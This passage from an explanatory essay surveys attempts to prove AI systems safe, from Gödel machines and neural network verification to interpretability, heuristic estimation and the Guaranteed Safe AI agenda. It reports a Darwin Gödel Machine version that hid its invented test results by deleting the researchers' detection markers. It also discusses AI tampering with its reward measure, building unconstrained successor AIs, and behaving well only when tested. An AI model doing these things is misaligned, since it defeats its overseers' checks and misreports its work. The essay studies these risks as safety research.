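3. If it finds one, the machine makes the switch. Otherwise it carries on unchanged.

The alternative in step 2 includes waiting for a better replacement, so Schmidhuber could show that every switch is the best available choice, given the axioms. The machine therefore never changes itself just because a new version did well in a few tests. It will also miss real improvements that it can't prove are improvements, and it may never find a useful proof. If the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, the machine can prove that a disastrous change is an improvement.

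Löb's theorem limits which changes a self-modifying machine can justify. The machine may well be able to prove that a faster arithmetic routine is worth installing. A new proof search with the same axioms is harder to justify, because much of its value lies in changes it will make later based on its own proofs. To count those changes as improvements, the old machine would need to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. Schmidhuber's optimality result doesn't justify that reliance, because it applies only to changes for which the machine has already found a proof.

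Goertzel called the Gödel machine an "obviously infeasible architecture" in a comment under *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The machine's search may have to examine an astronomical number of proofs. Better tools for automated proof have made a more modest version of the idea look practical. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) proposes requiring programs that can inspect and change themselves to attach a proof to every change. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the proof comes with the program's own next version instead of a stranger's program. It would work best for properties that don't depend on trusting later proofs, such as staying within a block of memory.

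Developers can also keep the self-modification and drop the proofs. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses language models to rewrite its own code and keeps the versions that do well on tests. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they asked it to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results. A single experiment isn't enough to estimate the risk per change, but this one shows how a change can pass a test and defeat its purpose.

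### Keeping the core fixed

In 2010, Goertzel proposed limiting what the system may modify. He called a system steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period, and he thought steadfastness should not be very hard to prove if some basic structure stays fixed. He named the design after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its goals.

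The "parent" is a goal evaluator, a separate program that rates each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. Inside the AI, a fixed program manages a search for better software. This program scores new predictors by how well they would have predicted the past, using stored records and a hard-wired test. It then installs whichever operating program the current predictor and the goal evaluator together rate highest. The search can also replace itself with a better search. The goal includes keeping this overall arrangement.

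Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He wrote that he had got partway through a proof, but he didn't publish one. When a reader said that designers should first prove that such a system won't tamper with its own measure of success, he replied that the system could do this only by changing the fixed architecture or the evaluator. A proof that both stay the same would therefore also prove that the system won't tamper with the measure.

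The conjecture leaves open what keeps the core unchanged. If the operating program cannot alter the core, perhaps because a verified kernel prevents it, the core stays the same whatever the AI's goals are. If the program can alter the core, the goal of preserving it helps only when the predictor correctly identifies which actions would damage it. The conjecture is therefore much easier to prove for a protected core.

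The ranking theorem already covers part of that version. It holds for every predictor P, so it still holds when the AI replaces P, even a billion times, as long as the planner, the goal function U and the interface stay fixed. The AI could even replace its planner after directly proving that the new code also picks the highest-rated action. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof concerns only the planner's loop. The ranking theorem doesn't guarantee that P is accurate, so each new P needs fresh evidence of its accuracy.

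Goertzel expected the evaluator to be the hard part. Another AI of the same design could do the job, but it would need its own evaluator, and the series would have to end with people or fixed code. Goals also need updating as the world changes, in a way that keeps their original spirit. He suggested basing the updates on the combined wishes of humanity, but acknowledged that contact with a superhuman AI would change those wishes, so the system wouldn't stay consistent with the original human goals forever. The goals could then drift far without any change to the protected code.

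A fixed core also doesn't limit what the AI builds on other machines. If it can write software and rent computers, it can create a second AI with a different planner. Under the ranking theorem, building the second AI is like any other action. The first AI will do it if P predicts outcomes that U rates highly, and the proof doesn't apply to the new machine.

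## Can any of this be done with learned neural networks?

The planner in the ranking theorem is a few lines of code, clearly separate from the predictor. Programmers don't write a separate planner for a trained neural network. The network consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. One such function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Any knowledge and goals the network has end up in the same weights, which have no labels showing what they represent.

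The proof about the planner relied on knowing its code, where the ratings appear, and what the predictor can alter. A network that chooses its next word or move may do something like rating its options, but its design doesn't determine where this happens. We could prove that the computer carries out the network's multiplications correctly, but the same proof would work for a network with any other goal.

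The people who first hoped for a proof expected the AI to be designed with one in mind. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky whether a learned vision system could be part of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy with this if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs. He was more worried about parts that produce policies directly, for example by altering policies and keeping whichever worked best in simulations. He worried most if such a part also controlled self-modification.

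Developers now train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, so the kind of component that worried Yudkowsky is central to many capable systems. Jacob Steinhardt, who also took part in the conversation, was less convinced than Yudkowsky that developers must build in safety from the start. He saw more of a sliding scale, where developers could add safety later with more technical work. The methods below are attempts to prove or estimate properties of networks that nobody designed with proofs in mind.

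### Bounding every neuron's output

Take a network with one input x and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Its output is y = 2a + 2b − 1. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron in turn. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 3. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property. Since x can't be both above and below 0, a and b can't both be positive, but the method doesn't take this into account because it gives each neuron a separate range.

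The loss grows with depth. Suppose y is the input to a second pair of neurons with the same weights. The method now allows inputs from −1 to 3, so a can be up to 3 and b up to 1, and the new upper bound is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 − 1 = 7. A third pair raises the bound to 15, and after ten pairs it is 2,047, although the true maximum is still 1.

Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels out, so a + b is at most 1 and y is at most 1. In this example the bound stays exact however many pairs we add. In most networks it does not, because the lines can overestimate the neurons and these errors can grow through later layers. At x = 0, for example, the first line gives 1/2 where the neuron gives 0.

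If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem into two cases. When x is at least 0, b is 0 and a is x, so no error is left. No error is left in a when x is at most 0, either. This method, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, splits the cases where they fail, and tries again. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid most of these splits, but they can't always avoid enough.

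### What the tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how 13 tools did on a shared set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The problems included these:

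| Network | Weights and other learned numbers | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | For given ranges of five inputs, the advice obeys a stated rule |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds in every state within set limits |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to a given image doesn't change its label |
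| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels of a given image don't change its label |

The size of the largest network, VGG-16, is misleading because the network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify because their parts multiply one another's outputs. The vision transformer problems used networks cut down to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. These networks labelled only 60% to 62% of unaltered images correctly.

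The competition tests language only indirectly. In one set of problems, a language model turns each sentence into a short list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons detects, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that this small network gives the right answer everywhere in a region around the numbers for a known sentence and its paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the region.

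Most of the image properties are also local. For example, a proof that a photograph of a cat keeps its label when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 doesn't extend to other photographs. The safety certificates cover every permitted state, which is closer to what a proof about goals would need, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it represents its calculation. ReluSplitter, a program used to create one set of problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. One such network labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could certify that the label was correct and that small changes to the image would not alter it. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of the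 same kind of images correctly. Even across six networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. Learned networks can therefore be designed for proof, but this has reduced their accuracy, and the properties proved are still very simple.

The verifiers are also ordinary software and can have bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from a tool called NeuralSAT, and 955 from a new tool with a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its two developers had an AI system write its code over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof with its answer. A small checker could then confirm the answer, whether a person or an AI wrote the tool.

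### Compact proofs

A verifier of this kind treats the network as a long calculation and ignores what the parts are for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the parts could make a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights.

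Researchers trained 151 small single-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible sequences, not just near a few examples.

They first examined the weights of one model, then confirmed that the others worked in the same way. The model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, and neither does a third path through the model, which carries the last number directly to the output.

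Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation, carried out on the weights of any model of this type, never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. Someone then runs the calculation on a particular model. Since the general argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. The researchers devised 102 such strategies. Four of them give an idea of the range, with rounded figures and the average guarantee across the 151 models:

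| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the model's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Use it and simplify the attention calculation further | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. They roughly measure how much the proof leaves unexplained.

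Running every sequence requires no understanding of the model, but there are 64⁴ of them, nearly 17 million. The next strategy uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. This leaves a number of cases proportional to 64³ and makes the proof about four million times shorter. The strategies with the shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

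Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to use the worst case. Suppose one part of a model contributes either 0 or 10 to a score, and another part contributes whichever number the first doesn't. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's lowest contribution separately can guarantee only 0, much as the simple ranges for a and b allowed both to reach 1 at once. Gross and colleagues found a way to track some of the ways parts vary together. Without it, the guarantee of 70.2% in the table would have been 34.9%.

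The researchers found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, so a short proof needed more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for models that matched the explanation more closely. Both findings are correlations in one tiny task, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary. But the reason behind them is general: a proof can skip a case only if we know something that makes checking it unnecessary.

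The proof of the ranking theorem could leave the predictor unexamined because the theorem would hold whatever ratings the predictor returned, including the worst possible ones. A guarantee of accuracy, however, depends on what the unexamined part does, so assuming the worst about that part weakens the guarantee. The only way to get an exact guarantee without examining that part is to test every input, which soon becomes impossible. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 pieces long.

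A proof about a trained network's goals would have the same difficulty. If no boundary limits how the rest of the network can affect the choice of action, any part might affect it, so whoever writes the proof has to examine each part or assume the worst about it.

Later work has used compact proofs to judge explanations. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Gross and others studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations published earlier by other researchers gave no useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accurate, simple explanations, while one that merely sounds plausible will produce a weak bound or a long proof.

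The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was small errors with no apparent pattern. When they simplified the combined attention calculation, the error was small. But when they simplified each of its component matrices and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their model had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

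### Estimating instead of proving

Suppose 10,000 parts of a calculation each have an error of about 0.01. The errors add up to about 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 1 if they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can rule it out. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them.

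Such an argument can give a wrong estimate, which a better explanation then corrects. Suppose that x in the two-neuron network is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Neuron a is above 0.5 a quarter of the time, and so is neuron b. If we treat them as unrelated, we estimate that both are above 0.5 in 1/16 of cases. This never happens, and the estimate falls to 0 once we account for how both neurons depend on x.

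The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help with safety. Suppose that a program examines an AI's outputs and labels one catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials to detect one. Someone who knew the program's structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million trials in all.

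The group doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm can use it to produce an estimate. This avoids a weakness of compact proofs, which have so far depended on researchers finding an explanation by hand. It would also let researchers analyze networks that people can't understand.

The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing could in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose a network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs, but the only explanation so far suggests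 an average of 0. Random testing would suggest an average of 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs. This difference matters for a system that might behave well only when tested, but the group has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

The most complete result so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied a basic type of network with random weights. Their method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with the average and spread of the inputs and how they vary together, then calculates how each layer changes these figures. More detailed versions also track how far the values depart from a bell curve.

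They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy requirement, the method is faster than random testing by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof replaces ReLU with smoother functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as random testing for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than random testing.

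The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. That many random tests would almost always miss such an event. If the method worked on trained networks, developers could train an AI to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in any test.

Trained networks are a different problem because training gives the weights a structure that random weights don't have. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggested this may be because it has good guarantees only for random weights. *Low probability estimation* discusses the group's earlier experiments on rare outputs in small trained language models. Methods that used the model's internals beat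 plain random testing, but the best of them searched for inputs that cause the rare output and didn't rely on an explanation of the network.

According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center hopes to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use the record to correct the estimates. The researcher who wrote it admits that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

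The group has a strong reason for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, nobody could feasibly work them out by examining the finished network. Recording every structure might cost as much as the training, doubling the total cost, but the group considered this a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

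Even a perfect estimate would depend on the range of inputs someone specified and on the program that labels outputs as catastrophic. Yudkowsky made a similar point about statistical tests in 2013. He trusted them for further cases of the same kind, but expected a much more intelligent system to face very different cases. The Alignment Research Center has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates, though again for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the whole programme an ambitious bet.

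### Do trained networks contain separate parts?

A proof about a planner would be much easier if training produced a planner. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They showed how to recover the model by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and observing what it does. This is good evidence that capable agents contain the information a predictor needs. It doesn't show that the information is stored in one place, because the method uses only the agent's behavior.

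Success at one narrow task requires less. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough for predicting orbits.

Researchers have also found parts that work somewhat like planners. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and found that certain parts of its memory store its planned moves. They also found connections that extend the planned paths from the boxes and the targets. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet often selected the last word of the second line before starting that line. When they replaced the planned word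 inside the model, it wrote a different line to fit the new word. They reported that their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The evidence on goals is more mixed. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They found 11 internal channels that track the cheese's location, and they could often send the network somewhere else by changing those channels. But they could control the network only partly, because it stored the goal in several overlapping places and also pursued other goals, depending on the maze.

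These experiments establish that some part of a network affects its plans, but changing one part and observing the effect can't show that no other part does. To prove something like the ranking theorem, we would need to rule out other parts. If an undiscovered part can override the planner in rare situations, a proof about the planner doesn't establish much about the network's actions.

There may also be no single correct way to divide a network. Researchers often propose an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that correspond to its steps. A standard test of such a match assumes that different steps use separate sets of neural activity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this may not be true of real networks. In experiments with small networks, it also found that several algorithms could fit the same network equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*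 (2026) lists whether researchers should expect a unique description as an open question. If one description puts the goal in a certain group of neurons and an equally good one doesn't, it is unclear what a proof about "the goal" would refer to.

Developers could instead train a network to have separate parts. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024) controlled which weights each kind of training example could change, which confined particular abilities to chosen regions of the network. They could then remove a region and most of the ability with it. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The parts responsible for simple tasks became small enough for people to understand. But the models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond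 tens of millions of non-zero weights.

This work supports Yudkowsky's view that building in a boundary is easier than finding one later, and it suggests that the boundary needn't be coded by hand. Neither group separated a planner from a predictor, though. A boundary that training encourages is also weaker than one that a verified kernel enforces, because training may move most of an ability into one region but leave traces of it elsewhere.

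### What nobody has proved about a frontier model

People can prove some things about a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as that it stops after a fixed number of words or that the probabilities it assigns to the next word add up to 1. These facts hold for any weights, so they don't distinguish a friendly model from a hostile one.

Nobody has published a proof that a frontier model chooses the actions it predicts will best serve some stated goal. Nor has anyone proved that such a model contains a separate planner, that its goals survive further training, or that it has no inner objective. Nobody has even proved a usefully low limit on how often one of these models gives a harmful answer to a realistic range of prompts. Larger computers alone wouldn't make these proofs possible, because nobody has specified most of these properties exactly in terms of the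 model's weights.

A developer could still write the short planner by hand and use a frontier model as its predictor P. The ranking theorem would hold for that system today, provided the model couldn't alter the planner. But a developer who wants a capable agent is likely to use the model to propose plans, predict their results, and score those results against a goal written in English. The model would then supply the list of actions, P, and U, and the proof would cover only the loop that compares the scores.

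## What does a proof about a computation say about the world?

Even a proof that covered a whole frontier model, and not just the loop around it, would describe only what happens inside a computer. Goertzel called an AI with such a proof internally Friendly. He distinguished this from physical Friendliness, which requires that the AI's actions turn out well for people. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* gives an extreme example in which aliens find and destroy any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ above 1,000. An AI that intelligent could satisfy every internal theorem and always choose the best action according to its beliefs, yet still cause Earth's destruction by existing.

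The proof would remain valid because it takes the AI's beliefs as given, and those beliefs don't include the aliens. Goertzel thought it made sense to assume such weird cases away, provided people stated the assumption. He was more worried about the laws of physics, which scientists infer from a finite number of observations. At best, he thought, someone might prove an AI physically Friendly the way a scientist in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible, by reasoning correctly from the physics of the day.

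He considered one case in which the gap almost disappears. If people lived as uploads (software copies of human minds) in the same computer as the AI, the AI's effects on them would happen inside the computer, and a proof could cover those effects, although somebody outside could still attack the machine.

Goertzel preferred to aim for AI that is statistically predictable. He proposed giving an AI two objectives, to achieve its goal and to keep it simple to estimate how well it will do so. Designers could require the estimate to be simple enough for a well-educated person to follow. This would discourage the AI from creating situations that nobody can analyse. But he didn't test the idea, and a simple estimate can still be wrong.

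### A true theorem about the wrong thing

A proof can also fail people because the specification doesn't express what they meant. In Yudkowsky's 2005 example, the AI satisfied its theorem by making "reward channel" refer to an internal counter. Yudkowsky added that the result would be terrible even if the term kept its intended meaning, because the system would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

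No proof can rule out this kind of error, because a proof connects one exact statement to another and an intention isn't an exact statement. Suppose a programmer writes a specification S, and a colleague doubts that it captures the programmer's intention. They could write the intention down as a second formal statement, T, and prove that S implies T. But then they would have to ask whether T captures the intention, and any further formal statement would raise the same question.

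People can still gather evidence about whether a specification matches what they intended. For example, the specification of the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n implies that the answer for n = 4 is 10. A programmer who meant to add only the even numbers expects 6, and so finds the mistake. The proof can establish that 10 follows from the specification, but a person has to notice that 10 is wrong. For a goal that covers the whole future of humanity, people can examine only a tiny share of the consequences and may disagree about many of them.

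Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do much of this checking. He described the link between human intentions and human designs as "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable", because human intelligence has the same faults. His AI would treat its programmers as fallible parts of the process that created it. It would examine that whole process, including the checking method, and report anything a human would call a mistake.

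This would be much better than hoping that a definition is right, but it relies on the AI knowing what people would call a mistake and having a reason to report one. A system that already pursues the wrong goal may understand the mistake perfectly and gain nothing by reporting it. The check therefore has to be in the design from the beginning, and an error in that part of the design could disable it.

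### Bringing the world into the proof

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued more ambitiously that proofs could cover events outside the computer, because people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Secure hardware would check a proof before allowing a dangerous action. Their example was terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software would produce only molecules that it could prove safe, and neither the machine making the DNA nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

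Their argument that only proof is enough relies on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms must violate it, and a powerful AI may find that situation.

However, a situation can fit the axioms and still be physically impossible, in which case the missing proof is harmless. The axioms can also leave out something real. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack on a chip in which a hidden capacitor slowly charges whenever a rare instruction runs, and eventually lets the attacker in. A security proof based on the chip's official design would be valid even though the actual chip was insecure. They list related unsolved problems, including how to bound the errors in treating a physical device as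 a computation and how to build sensors whose readings people can trust.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches a name and a common structure. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
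- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI decides how fast to charge a large group of batteries that share a cable with 10,000 homes. The cable can safely carry 50 megawatts (MW). According to the world model, each home has a fuse that limits it to 3 kilowatts, so the homes can't draw more than 30 MW in total. The specification is that the load on the cable never exceeds 50 MW, so the verifier can approve any proposal to charge at 20 MW or less.

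The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to examine its proposals. A limit like this also gives the AI no reason to push the measurement to an extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A load of 40 MW fully meets the limit, and lowering it to 30 MW would bring no further credit, but a system that maximises a score can always gain by exploiting the difference between the score and what people wanted.

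### Where the complexity goes

Unlike the ranking theorem, this kind of guarantee covers physical results, so it needs a description of the world that people have good reason to believe. The proof must account for the complexity of the AI's surroundings, but not of the AI itself. In the cable example, the verifier needs several facts about fuses, homes and the cable, but none about the neural network.

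A world model can be much simpler than the world because it only has to cover what the specification mentions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Yudkowsky's internal theorem is close to level 5 because it needs no facts about the world outside the processor, but it also guarantees nothing about that world.

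People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. An accurate model of everything an AI might affect would therefore need the same examination as the AI. They propose instead listing a range of things that people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The proof about the fuse works this way, since it holds whatever the residents of the homes switch on.

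The model may also be wrong, and this risk accumulates over time, just as the risk of losing a goal accumulates over many self-modifications. Suppose the cable's model has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in any minute, regardless of what happened in earlier minutes, perhaps because someone connects a factory without telling the operator. A policy that is safe in the model is then guaranteed at least a 98.6% chance of a safe day, but only a 0.5% chance of a safe year. The true chances may be much better, since many errors in the model are harmless. Still, guaranteeing safety over a long period requires either an extremely reliable model or regular checks that the model still holds.

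Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. Both points are right. They also argued that accurate models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably. This is less convincing. The AI would only need a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try. And even if the AI had a good model, people might not be able to write it down or check it.

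### What Safeguarded AI has done so far

Dalrymple later launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

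ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the programme needed, but it cancelled that plan in 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models.

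The plan for the gatekeeper also changed. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to the programme's public page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems but let the existing projects finish.

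Those projects have produced useful groundwork. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the chains. A group at Oxford works on power grids, and its *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists a learning method for coordinating large numbers of flexible devices, such as home batteries, while accounting for the network's limits. Neither result is a deployed AI system with a proved guarantee about the physical world, but the programme runs until the end of 2027.

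ARIA now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because attackers can test the results quickly and the need is urgent, but most of the relevant world is inside computers. Success would show that AI can make proofs about software take much less work. It would provide little evidence that people can model a city or a human body well enough to prove something about it.

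### Can people model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs about software can't guarantee what happens in the physical world, at least not soon. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail. This didn't prove that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

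Dickson accused the proponents of promising failure rates of zero. This is a fair criticism of some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims, such as that provably safe systems could stop a biological attack at every stage. It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues because, as Martinez Suñe replied in a comment, their specifications may involve probabilities of harm, so their approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

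The disagreement about biology is harder to settle. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need data on its initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

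Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety proof needs a model that is true but not necessarily exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is less exact than one that predicts 43.7, but it is easier to get right. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for much that couldn't. It doesn't need complete initial conditions, just as the cable's model doesn't need to specify which kettles are on.

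Ammann applied this to viruses. She suggested that scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and finding that none lets the virus in. They wouldn't need to simulate a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

The reply removes Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation, but the smaller task is still very hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The proof would also cover only one route to harm. Dickson had pointed out that someone might insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. A much narrower guarantee looks more realistic. One of Dickson's critics noted that the original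 proposals included DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That guarantee requires a list of sequences and does not cover new pathogens.

Dickson's objection about physical machines has held up well. Even if a DNA machine comes with a valid proof of safety, the buyer still has to know that the proof describes this particular machine, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a system, but acknowledged that people would also have to trust the hardware. Her 2026 plan for the programme still lists this as an open challenge.

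He also expected that any AI able to help with the modelling would already be dangerous, so its help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and point out gaps in them while people kept control of the result. ARIA's experience partly supports both views. AI has become useful for formal work sooner than Dalrymple expected, but the same progress made it less likely that the world would agree on gatekeepers in time.

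### A power grid and an open-ended agent

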